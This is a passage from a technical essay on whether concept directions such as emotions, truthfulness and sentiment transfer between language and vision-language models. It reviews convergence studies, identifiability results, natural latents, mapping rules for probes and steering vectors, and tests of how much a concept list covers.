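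Real observations do not meet the second condition. One picture can have many captions, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their data contain the same information. They also limit the argument to models that must perform many tasks, since a system built for one narrow task may do better with a shortcut.

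"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests its hypothesis on real models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, the paper finds the nearest other pictures according to a vision model and the nearest other captions according to a language model, then measures how many match. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. The paper leaves open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

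### What the critics found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can appear more alike when they aren't. Some similarity measures give higher scores when activations have more dimensions, even if the activations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs of layers that could score highly.

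To correct for both, they shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and repeated the whole comparison each time. They then took a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Calibration turns a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 into 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied it to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' full tables of similarities between inputs and is 1 when the tables match up to scale. Calibration lowered the correlation between vision-language CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. When they compared nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

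Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend. When the score is the best match over all layers, the threshold depends on how many dimensions each model effectively uses. In one family of models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of each model alone. When they used a fixed layer in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. Whether models are converging on distances is therefore still open.

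The nearest-neighbour result depends on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between the ten nearest pictures and the ten nearest captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle, so the two models easily agree. In a very large collection, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

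This suggests that "anger" has a better chance of recurring than a fine distinction, such as between irritation and resentment. But a vision model and a language model are hard to match. Agreement between two models of the same kind did not fall in this way as the collection grew, so the result is only weak evidence against transfer between language models.

None of these measures tests how the models use their representations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined this in 14 language models with 800 reasoning problems. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The average accuracy was 66%, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that the probes relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the problems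 tested. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, the probes were only slightly more accurate than guessing, so they may have found little of that information.

Their comparison with untrained models is more informative. The average CKA was 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, and nearest neighbours also matched more closely between the untrained models. Dimension alone could have inflated the CKA values but is unlikely to explain the neighbour result. Two models can therefore look similar before either has learned any concepts, because they have similar architectures and process the same text.

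### Models with identical outputs

Identifiability theory is the study of how much a model's outputs determine its inner workings. For language models, one question is how much two models' activations can differ if both models assign the same probability to every next token after every text.

At the last layer, a typical language model has one activation f(x) for the text x and a fixed vector g(y) for each token y. The score of a token is f(x) · g(y), and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Comparing each token with a reference token y₀ gives

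log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model has the same probabilities, its activation f′(x) and token vectors g′(y) must give the same number for every token. Each token therefore provides one linear equation that connects f(x) with f′(x). If f(x) has d dimensions, and d of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, the equations have a single solution:

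f(x) = A f′(x)

The matrix A is the same for every text. If the same tokens also meet this condition in the second model, and the two models have the same number of dimensions, the conversion also works in reverse. Roeder and colleagues published an early result of this kind in 2021. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) summarises the general finding that training to predict tokens fixes a representation only up to an invertible linear map.

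For example, suppose the vectors for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The activation (2, 1) gives the scores 2, 1 and 0. If a second model has the vector (0.5, 0) for "yes" and the same vectors for the other two tokens, it needs the activation (4, 1) to get the same scores, so A halves the first number. Without the condition on the tokens, some numbers in the activation would have no effect on the scores. If the vector for "no" were (−1, 0) in both models, for instance, the scores would not depend on the second number, and the models could store completely different things there.

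An invertible linear map preserves some properties of the activations but not others:

| Property of one model's last layer | Must the other model have it? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read anger | Yes, and the converted probe gives the same scores |
| The change from "she walks" to "she walked" is parallel to the change from "she jumps" to "she jumped" | Yes |
| Adding a direction makes an angry word more likely | Yes, after converting the direction |
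| The directions for anger and certainty are perpendicular | No |
| Angry texts are closer to frightened ones than to happy ones | No |

The first three hold either in every model with these outputs or in none. *All or None* (2024) reports this kind of result for the linear properties of next-token predictors. The last two can change because the map may stretch some directions more than others, which is another reason not to define an ontology's relations by cosines.

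This argument applies to use as well as reading, but only at the last layer. Two models could compute the same output in different ways, and most tests of concepts take place in earlier layers. Models from different families also often have different sets of tokens, in which case their outputs cannot be identical.

Nearly identical outputs don't guarantee nearly matching activations either. If every token vector has an absolute value of at most 0.001 in some dimension, a difference of 10 between two models' activations in that dimension changes a token's score by at most 0.01. The models could then make almost the same predictions while differing in whatever that dimension represents. The theorem also does not imply that anger, or any other human concept, is a direction at all, so there may be none to find.

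Real models seem to match only approximately. Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation, which preserves angles, often transfers directions nearly as well as the best linear map. This is a closer match than the theorem requires, because the theorem also allows stretching. They show that the way models normalise their activations fixes the angles within each model, but this does not explain why the angles in two models should agree. They conjecture that both models learned the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

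### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents starts from the world instead of the models. A latent variable is something that one infers from observations without seeing it directly. It is natural for two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the latent variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
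- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

The bias of a coin nearly meets both conditions. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 700 heads, one should expect about 700 in the second. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias mediates between them. Either batch alone also gives an estimate of the bias that is within about 3 percentage points 95% of the time, so the bias is approximately redundant.

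The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to all the observations but explain them with different latent variables. If Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates, then Alice's is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's can work out Alice's. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other.

In the exact case, redundancy means that one can calculate Alice's variable from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same answer. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's variable is known, so the two answers must be independent too. Two answers that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary, so Alice's variable can have only one value for each value of Bob's. The conditions and the conclusion can also hold approximately, as they do for the coin.

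Suppose Bob's variable consists of the coin's bias and the result of the first toss. It still mediates between the two batches, so Alice can recover the bias from it. But she can't recover the first toss from the bias, because the second batch contains no information about that toss. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation only for the bias, which is the natural part of Bob's variable.

Anger probably doesn't meet the conditions for a natural latent in human writing. If it did, any model that predicted the writing well and used variables that mediate between its parts would have to contain information about anger. When an email becomes angry only at the end, anger fails redundancy because the first half doesn't reveal it. Anger also fails mediation, because the first half still helps predict the topic of the second even when the writer is known to be angry. A combination of topic,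 mood and writing style might do better, but it isn't on the researcher's list.

Even for a natural latent, the translation can be any function, so the second model might not store the variable as a direction. The theorem also does not imply that the model uses the variable for the task the researcher is testing.

Whether most human concepts are approximately natural is an empirical question. Wentworth expects that they are. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he describes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as holding the opposing view, that the concepts of advanced AI systems will be fundamentally alien. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10% to 20%. If it is right, he expects research on models' internals to find only weak correlations that generalise badly.

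### Reasons to expect different concepts

The simplest rival explanation for agreement between models is that they learned from similar human data, which also accounts for shared unused labels. This explanation applies to vision models too, since they mostly train on photographs people took of things that interested them. A model trained on satellite images or protein structures might divide up its data quite differently.

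Several philosophical critics also question what convergence between models shows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, says there is no consensus on what models are converging to.

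The simplest version of this explanation is that models agree because they have all learned which words occur together. Murphy and Brostow tested this using the Jacobian lens, the method described earlier for finding the direction that most increases a model's tendency to say a given word. They compared the arrangement of 1,456 such directions in 23 language models from five families. The average CKA between models of different families was 0.78 in the late layers and fell only to 0.72 after they removed what word co-occurrence could predict. Simple co-occurrence therefore doesn't explain most of the agreement. But the models could still have learned more complicated patterns from the same texts. To separate those from patterns in the world, researchers would need to compare models trained on texts with as little in common as possible.

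Shared training text is a good reason to expect "anger" to recur in another language model. If that text is why the models agree, this may not matter much to someone who works only with language models. It becomes a problem if they extend the list of concepts to models trained on other data, or treat the agreement as proof that the list describes reality.

Training objectives can also make models differ. Shi and colleagues prove for a simplified learner that two versions of contrastive training can produce the same ordering of input pairs by distance but different distances. Their tests on trained networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions, so the proof shows only that such a difference is possible. Murphy and Brostow found that the activations of vision models trained without labels aligned with those of language models, but the directions that affected the output did not.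 A concept could therefore have a similar position in two models but affect their outputs differently.

In a reply to Wentworth's post, one commenter predicts that AI systems will share concepts that help to predict the natural world, such as "electron", but not concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". A system that doesn't experience effort may have no use for the idea of difficulty. The commenter puts human values in the second group. Another commenter answers that any system that predicts people well must represent their values, because people's behaviour depends on them. Both could be right, since a model can represent human values to predict people without acting on those values.

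"Certainty" can mean how sure a speaker sounds or how sure the model is of its own answer. The speaker's certainty is part of the text, and every language model benefits from tracking it. The model's certainty depends on its own knowledge and computations, which no training text describes. The researcher therefore has more reason to expect the first kind to recur, and she should test the two separately in each new model.

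## Testing transfer across models and architectures

A researcher can test a list of concepts in a second model by first extracting the concepts' directions again from that model. She can then map the first model's directions into the second model and measure how well they substitute for the second model's own.

### Estimating the same list in each model

Re-extraction repeats the whole procedure for each model, including choosing the layer and testing whether the model uses the concept. When Blas and colleagues did this for personality traits in 14 models, the traits held up better than the relations that human theory predicts between them.

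An entry can also fail in a second model because that model is less capable, as the grammaticality probe did in the weakest of 25 models. Before deciding that a model lacks a concept, the researcher should check whether the model can do tasks that require it.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* repeats the extraction in three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3). For each of six emotions, the researchers averaged the activations on examples of that emotion and subtracted the average over all six. They then removed the main directions along which activations on neutral examples vary, because these have little to do with emotion.

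To test whether each model uses its vectors, they showed it photographs of faces and asked how the person felt. They added an emotion vector at every position that belonged to the image, with a push half as long as a typical activation. The table shows how the log-probabilities of the emotion words changed:

| Model | Matching emotion | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +4.96 | −1.43 |
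| InternVL3.5 | +2.19 | −0.52 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.29 | −0.19 |

A rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140, and a rise of 1.29 multiplies it by about 3.6. Random directions of the same length changed the matching emotion by at most 0.19. All three models therefore pass the same test. The effects differ greatly in size, but the sizes are not strictly comparable because equal relative pushes can have unequal side effects.

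The six vectors also had nearly the same arrangement in every model. The CKA between two models' sets of vectors was 0.94 to 1.00 (median 0.99) when both sets came from the same examples. Within a single model, the CKA between sets made from different sources of examples was 0.69 to 0.98 (median 0.90). The choice of examples thus affected the arrangement more than the choice of model did.

The relations on which the models agreed depended on the photographs used. In all three models, disgust was close to happiness and fear was close to anger with photographs from the RAF-DB data set, but disgust was close to anger and fear was close to surprise with photographs from AffectNet. A researcher who had used only RAF-DB would have found the odd relation between disgust and happiness in all three models, and might have taken it for a general fact about how models represent emotions. Researchers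 should therefore use at least two independent sources of examples in each model, and should not count a relation as confirmed if it changes with the source.

### Two rules for carrying directions

To compare a concept's position in two models, the researcher maps a direction from model A into model B without using any examples of the concept in B:

1. She runs both models on the same neutral texts, without concept labels, and records the activations h_A and h_B.
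2. She fits an affine map from A to B, h_B ≈ M h_A + b. She chooses M and b to make the squared errors small, with a penalty on large entries in M so that the map doesn't fit noise.
3. She separately fits a map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c.
4. She carries a steering direction δ forward, as Mδ.
5. She carries a probe w through the transpose of the reverse map, as Nᵀw. (Transposing a matrix turns its rows into columns.)
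6. She tests both in B and compares each with B's own direction for the same concept.

Sadeghi and Becker used this procedure and credit the two rules to earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

The rules differ because a steering direction is a change in an activation, while a probe turns an activation into a score. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the mapped activation moves by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

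The offset b cancels. For a probe, to calculate A's score from an activation in B, one first has to translate that activation back into A:

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the AUROC, although the researcher may need a new cut-off.

Using the wrong rule can put texts in the wrong order. Suppose model A's activations have two numbers and model B's have three. B's numbers are A's first doubled, A's second halved, and a third with no counterpart in A.

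In model A, a probe with weights (1, 1) scores two texts with activations (3, 4) and (1, 8) as 7 and 9. In model B, the first two activation values for these texts are (6, 2) and (2, 4). The correctly transferred probe, (0.5, 2, 0), again gives 7 and 9. The steering rule would have turned the probe into (2, 0.5, 0), which gives 13 and 6.

B's third number is also the reason the researcher fits two maps. When the models have different numbers of dimensions, M has no inverse, so she has to fit the reverse map separately.

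The rules agree when the map is a rotation, because the transpose of the reverse map is then the forward map. A researcher who uses only rotations can therefore use the forward map to carry both kinds of direction, but she assumes that neither model stretches the space relative to the other.

### Results from three language models

Sadeghi and Becker transferred their directions for truthfulness and sentiment between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in which they had compared reading and steering. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences and used another 3,200 to choose the penalty.

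For probes, they calculated the share of the target's performance above chance that the carried probe kept:

(carried AUROC − 0.5) / (target's own AUROC − 0.5)

If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried probe has 0.90, the share is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.96 − 0.50), or 87%. For steering, the share was the effect of the carried mean difference divided by the effect of the target's own mean difference, at the same level of side effects.

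| From → to | Truthfulness: probe kept | Truthfulness: steering kept | Sentiment: probe kept | Sentiment: steering kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The percentage was higher for probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

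The results do not clearly show that models share probes for a concept more than they share steering directions. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as at least 80% and weak sharing as below 50%. By these criteria, only Llama to Gemma for truthfulness showed strong sharing of the probe and weak sharing of the steering direction. Two sentiment comparisons showed strong sharing of both, and the other nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between the thresholds.

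The probe figures are also inflated because the AUROC can't exceed 1. Suppose the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, and the carried probe separates the groups by only two-thirds as many standard deviations. The carried probe's AUROC is then about 0.90, which is still 84% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probe. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the separations directly, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation, and the advantage over steering remained in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

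Part of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A direction may lose its effect because the map is poor in that part of the space, even if both models represent the concept similarly. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker say that no pair could have been classed as sharing neither direction. The 12 comparisons also overlap, since each of the three models takes part in 8 of them.

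The controls show more clearly that the choice of rule matters. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance (a negative figure means the probe did worse than guessing). When Gemma's mean differences were carried to other models by the probe rule, their steering effect was −13% to 7% of the target's own, compared with 62% to 81% by the correct rule. A researcher who used one rule for both could have mistaken the error for a difference between the models.

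They also replaced the affine map with a rotation for the probes. The rotation worked about as well in ten comparisons, but clearly worse for sentiment with Gemma as the target, where the probes kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% with the affine map.

The cosine between a carried direction and the target's own direction can be misleading too. For sentiment, the mean differences carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, no better than those of directions calculated from shuffled labels. Yet they had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own mean difference. Most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a carried direction can steer sentiment without resembling it.

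Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with their direction for "unknown", which in effect means "about to decline". Probes transferred to another model kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance. On questions that the target model had been answering wrongly and inconsistently, steering with the transferred direction produced 30% to 79% as many extra refusals to answer as steering with the target's own direction. The sets of questions that the three models couldn't answer overlapped only moderately. A direction can therefore transfer even though the models differ on the cases it applies to, which matters for any ontology entry about a model's own knowledge.

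The mean difference may not be the best direction to transfer between models. After mapping, the regularised discriminant with λ = 10τ, which lies between the best probe and the mean difference, steered the target model better than the mean difference did in all six pairs for sentiment, but in only two for truthfulness. It therefore makes sense to map several directions and choose between them on one set of examples before testing on another.

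### Emotion directions in vision-language models

The emotion study tested steering across models with a simpler map. All three models have activations of 4,096 numbers, so the researchers could compare their vectors directly. The cosine between matching vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL was almost exactly zero for all seven sources of examples, as one would expect from models whose axes have no shared meaning. Between InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, the cosine was about 0.7 for vectors from images and 0.93 for vectors from text. InternVL3.5 contains a language model based on Qwen3, so these two models are not fully independent.

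The researchers then showed the same 3,000 pictures to two models and fitted the rotation that best matched their activations. They did this once with neutral faces and once with ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The fitting used none of the emotion vectors or emotion labels. They applied the rotation to Ministral-3's vectors and used the results to steer Qwen3-VL:

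| Vectors added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with its own vectors | Matching emotion | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ministral-3, unmapped | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| From Ministral-3, random rotation | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| From Ministral-3, ImageNet map | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
| From Ministral-3, neutral-face map | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1.00 | +4.96 | −1.43 |

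The mapped vectors promoted the right emotion and suppressed the others, while the unmapped ones had almost no effect. Pushing in the opposite direction reversed the effect. The random rotation control failed even though it preserves the angles between the six vectors, which shows that the vectors have to point in the right directions in the target model. The ImageNet map makes it unlikely that the result depends on slight expressions in the supposedly neutral faces.

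The map fitted on neutral faces was better than the one fitted on ImageNet photographs, which are less like the test pictures. This supports the suspicion that some of the loss in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment came from fitting the maps on unrelated text. A researcher could fit a map on texts that resemble the concept's examples in style and subject but don't vary in the concept. The number of examples also matters, since the cosine was 0.70 with 3,000 neutral faces and 0.38 with 100.

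The researchers fitted the maps only on pictures, but the same maps also transferred vectors extracted from stories. After the ImageNet map, Ministral-3's story vectors had a cosine of only 0.29 with Qwen3-VL's story vectors but still raised the matching emotion by 3.01. Between the two related models, mapping slightly weakened the effect. InternVL3.5's image vectors raised the matching emotion in Qwen3-VL by 4.83 without mapping and by 4.46 after the neutral-face map.

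Another of the study's tests shows that a map between models can appear to succeed just because it is tested on the vectors it was fitted to. The researchers fitted a rotation to the six pairs of matching vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, which gave cosines of at least 0.98. The figure was still 0.87 when they replaced one model's vectors with random ones, because a rotation in a space with thousands of dimensions has enough freedom to line up six vectors. Of these tests, only the held-out one gives evidence of a shared arrangement. In it, they fitted the rotation on five emotions and tested it on the sixth, and the average cosine was between 0.13 and 0.45, depending on the source, and close to zero for random vectors.

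They also averaged the mapped vectors from all three models and all seven sources, then transferred the averages to Gemma 3 12B, which had not been used to make them. With the neutral-face map, the averaged vectors raised the matching emotion by 3.59, almost as much as Gemma's own vectors (3.66). Vectors from a single model raised it by 2.66 to 2.90. However, the averaged vectors didn't suppress the other emotions. The improvement may also come partly from combining several sources of examples rather than several models.

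These tests are narrow because they cover only six emotions, mainly measure the probability of a few words immediately after the prompt, and use only faces that the target model had already classified correctly. Removing a model's own emotion vectors impaired its recognition of emotions, but the experiments between models only added vectors. They therefore show that adding a vector from another model is enough to change the target's answer, but not that the target depends on the same direction to recognize emotions in faces.

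### Anchor prompts as shared coordinates

Making a separate map for every pair of models is laborious when there are many models. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) instead describe every model's directions relative to the same 300 prompts, called anchors, which they took from standard benchmarks. For each model, they subtracted the average anchor activation from each anchor's activation and scaled the results to length 1. A direction's coordinates are its cosines with these 300 vectors, so every model's directions have 300 coordinates, however many dimensions its activations have.

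For example, suppose each activation in a model consists of two numbers, and the model's three anchor vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). The anger direction (0.6, 0.8) has the coordinates 0.6, 0.8 and −0.96. If a second model stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, its anchors are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8), and its anger direction is (0.8, 0.6). The coordinates are still 0.6, 0.8 and −0.96.

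To use the shared coordinates in a new model, one multiplies each of its anchor vectors by the matching coordinate and adds them up. In the second model this gives

0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (1, 0) − 0.96 × (−0.6, −0.8) ≈ (1.38, 1.37)

The cosine between this vector and the model's own anger direction is 0.99. The reconstruction isn't exact, because the anchors are unevenly spread and overlap. It also can't recover any part of a direction that lies outside the anchors' span.

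Kim and Han tested ten concepts, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. They averaged the coordinates from the source models and tested the result on a model they had left out. Among the families other than Gemma, the average cosine between matching directions was 0.79. Classifiers trained on the other models' coordinates distinguished positive from negative examples in the left-out model with an average AUROC of 0.95. Steering with the reconstructed refusal direction raised the refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points on prompts from other benchmarks.

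The 0.79 figure is probably too high an estimate for new models, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise the similarity between families. Calculating that similarity requires the model's own directions, and therefore labelled examples, so a researcher with no labelled examples for a new model would have to choose its layer another way.

Confounds are a larger problem, because the positive and negative examples for some concepts came from different sources. The positive examples were toxic online comments for toxicity and school-level word problems for mathematics, while the negative ones were news articles and questions from another benchmark, respectively. The average AUROC in the four aligned families was 1.00 for both concepts, but 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for anger versus joy, where both groups came from the same data set. The perfect scores may therefore reflect differences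 between the kinds of text, such as comments and news articles, rather than the concepts. The refusal result is better evidence because it involved a change in behaviour, but the direction was derived from harmful and harmless requests, so "harmful request" might be a better label.

Gemma was the exception, with an average cosine of only 0.19 with the other families, possibly because a few very large values in its activations dominate the cosines. Sadeghi and Becker used a later version of Gemma, and its mean differences hardly worked as probes. At the layer they studied, its activations had a norm of about 40,000, compared with about 10 in Llama and 40 in Qwen. The emotion study also used that later version, but removed the main directions of neutral variation before comparing vectors, and transfer to Gemma succeeded. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the studies differ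 in many other ways. A researcher could test the explanation by removing those directions from the anchor activations and recalculating the coordinates.

### Carrying the directions of words

Murphy and Brostow transferred directions from the Jacobian lens, each of which promotes one word in a model's output. These directions behave like probes when a model's coordinates change. If v is a word's direction and δ is a small change to the activations, the word's score changes by about v · δ, and this product has to stay the same in the new coordinates.

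Steering instead adds a word's direction to a model's activations, so Murphy and Brostow used rotations, for which the two rules for carrying a direction between models agree. They fitted rotations between language models on 6,000 words, then used them to carry the directions of 300 other words from one model to another. No test word shared a stem with a word used for fitting, so a rotation fitted on "elephants" was never tested on "elephant". The rotations achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch the space.

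Their comparisons included the following controls:

| Direction used in the target model | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The target's own direction for the word | How large an effect is possible |
| A random direction | How large an effect any push would have |
| A direction carried by a rotation fitted to wrongly matched words | Whether the map depends on matching the right words |
| A direction carried by a map fitted on ordinary activations | Whether word directions give a better map than activations do |

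The fixed vectors that models use to score words at the output don't fully explain the agreement between families either. The CKA between families was 0.64 for these vectors and 0.78 for word directions in late layers. Shuffling the words lowered the CKA for word directions to 0.002.

Murphy and Brostow also carried directions into other kinds of model. In one example, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only version of Llama and added it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog. In these experiments, the answer changed only for the region of the image where they had added the direction. They also steered image classifiers that had never been trained on text, and carried the classifiers' directions back into a language model.

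The method has three drawbacks for validating an ontology. First, fitting the rotation requires many matched words or class names, whereas the affine maps needed only unlabelled text. Second, each word must be a single token in every model. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 met Murphy and Brostow's conditions, and an entry such as "honesty-humility" could not meet them. Third, the method selects directions for their effect on the output, so it reveals less about how a model represents a concept while processing input.

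### What counts as another architecture

In these studies, "another architecture" often means another family of decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Only a few of the comparisons include other kinds of model. Decoder-only transformers can differ in size, training data, tokenization and many design details, but researchers can record an activation at the last token of a prompt in all of them.

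| Kind of model | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|
| Language models of different families | Probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment, ten behavioural concepts through anchors, and word directions |
| Vision-language models | Six emotions. Two of the three main models have related language components |
| Image classifiers built as transformers | Word and class directions, carried both to and from language models |
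| An image generator (SDXL) | Word directions added to the output of its text encoders, which changed the object in the picture |

The image classifiers are the strongest evidence of transfer to a different kind of system, because they learned from labelled pictures without text. But the concepts were classes of objects, which pictures show directly, so this result gives little reason to expect a direction for honesty to transfer. The image generator produces pictures by diffusion, gradually removing noise. Murphy and Brostow changed only the description it received, so their result doesn't show that the diffusion network itself contains the same directions.

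None of these experiments included an encoder-decoder language model, a diffusion language model or a language model built entirely from state-space layers. Each would require changes to the procedure:

- **State-space models** summarise earlier text in a state of fixed size instead of looking back at individual positions. The concept may be in that state as well as in the activations that pass between layers, so the researcher should test both.
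- **Encoder-decoder models** process the input in one network and write the output in another. In the encoder, every position can use the text on both sides, so its last token has no special role. The researcher has to decide which network to compare with a decoder-only model, and probably to average over positions.
- **Diffusion language models** revise many positions over a series of steps. The same sentence can have different activations at each step, so the researcher has to fix the step or fit a map for each one.

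A single failure to transfer a direction between architectures would be weak evidence that architecture matters. Suppose a direction from a large chat model is mapped into FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder model, and has no effect. FLAN-T5 also differs in its training data and may be much smaller, either of which could explain the failure. The researcher should first extract the concept's direction from FLAN-T5 itself. If that direction doesn't work either, the failure isn't evidence against the map. If it does work, she should map the original direction into a decoder-only model similar to FLAN-T5 in size and training. Architecture becomes a likely explanation only if the original direction works there but repeatedly fails in FLAN-T5, with maps that fit equally well.

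## Finding what the ontology leaves out or gets wrong

An ontology can omit most of what determines a model's output even if every concept in it passes its tests. The tests examine only the listed concepts and the relations between them, so they can't reveal a missing concept. To look for gaps, a researcher can rebuild the model's activations using only the directions for the listed concepts and see what the model can no longer do.

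### How much the list covers

Write m for the average activation, and ĥ for the vector closest to h that she can reach from m by adding multiples of the listed directions. The share of the variation in activations that the list reconstructs is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

To measure coverage of behaviour, she replaces h with ĥ while the model runs. She compares its performance with that of the unmodified model and of a model that gets m for every input:

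behaviour recovered = (score with ĥ − score with m) / (score with h − score with m)

Suppose the email model sorts 95% of emails correctly when it runs normally, 25% when every activation is replaced with m, and 60% when each is replaced with ĥ. The list then recovers (60 − 25)/(95 − 25) = 35/70, or half, of the behaviour.

The two figures can differ widely. For example, suppose the email model's activation has three unrelated numbers: the email's length with a variance of 80, its topic with a variance of 15, and the writer's anger with a variance of 5. Only topic and anger affect where the email goes. A list with those two concepts reconstructs 20% of the variance and all of the behaviour. A list with length and topic reconstructs 95% of the variance, but the model can no longer identify which emails should go to a manager. Similarly, the word directions from the Jacobian lens accounted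 for little of the variance, but removing them nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning.

Both figures need a baseline. In a space with d dimensions, k random directions reconstruct k/d of the variance on average. For 171 directions and activations of 4,096 numbers, that is 4.2%, so a list of 171 emotions that reconstructed 4% would be no better than chance. The upper limit is the share of variance reconstructed by the 171 directions along which activations vary most.

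Recovering the behaviour shows that the listed directions are sufficient for a task. To test whether they are necessary, the researcher sets all of them to their average, as in the ablation of a single direction:

h′ = m + (h − ĥ)

Both results can vary with the task. For example, an emotion list might recover most of a model's behaviour when the model is comforting someone, but hardly any when it is doing arithmetic.

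### Listed concepts and learned features

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used both tests to compare human-specified features with sparse autoencoders. They studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the indirect object, here "Anna".

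They described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for each value of an attribute was the average activation on sentences with that value, minus the overall average. They then approximated an activation as

h ≈ m + v(object = Anna) + v(repeated = Tom) + v(order = object first)

To change the object to "Lucy", they subtracted the vector for "Anna" and added the one for "Lucy". As a reference, they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence that contained "Lucy". The two interventions led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every part of the model they tested. This is weak evidence for the repeated name, because the prediction often matched the reference even without an intervention.

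The autoencoders gave less control. Those trained on the task's sentences could change the order and, to a small extent, the object, but only by editing more features. Those trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more features, and sometimes the edits discarded almost the entire activation. These general-text autoencoders did no better than task-trained ones whose feature directions were fixed at random.

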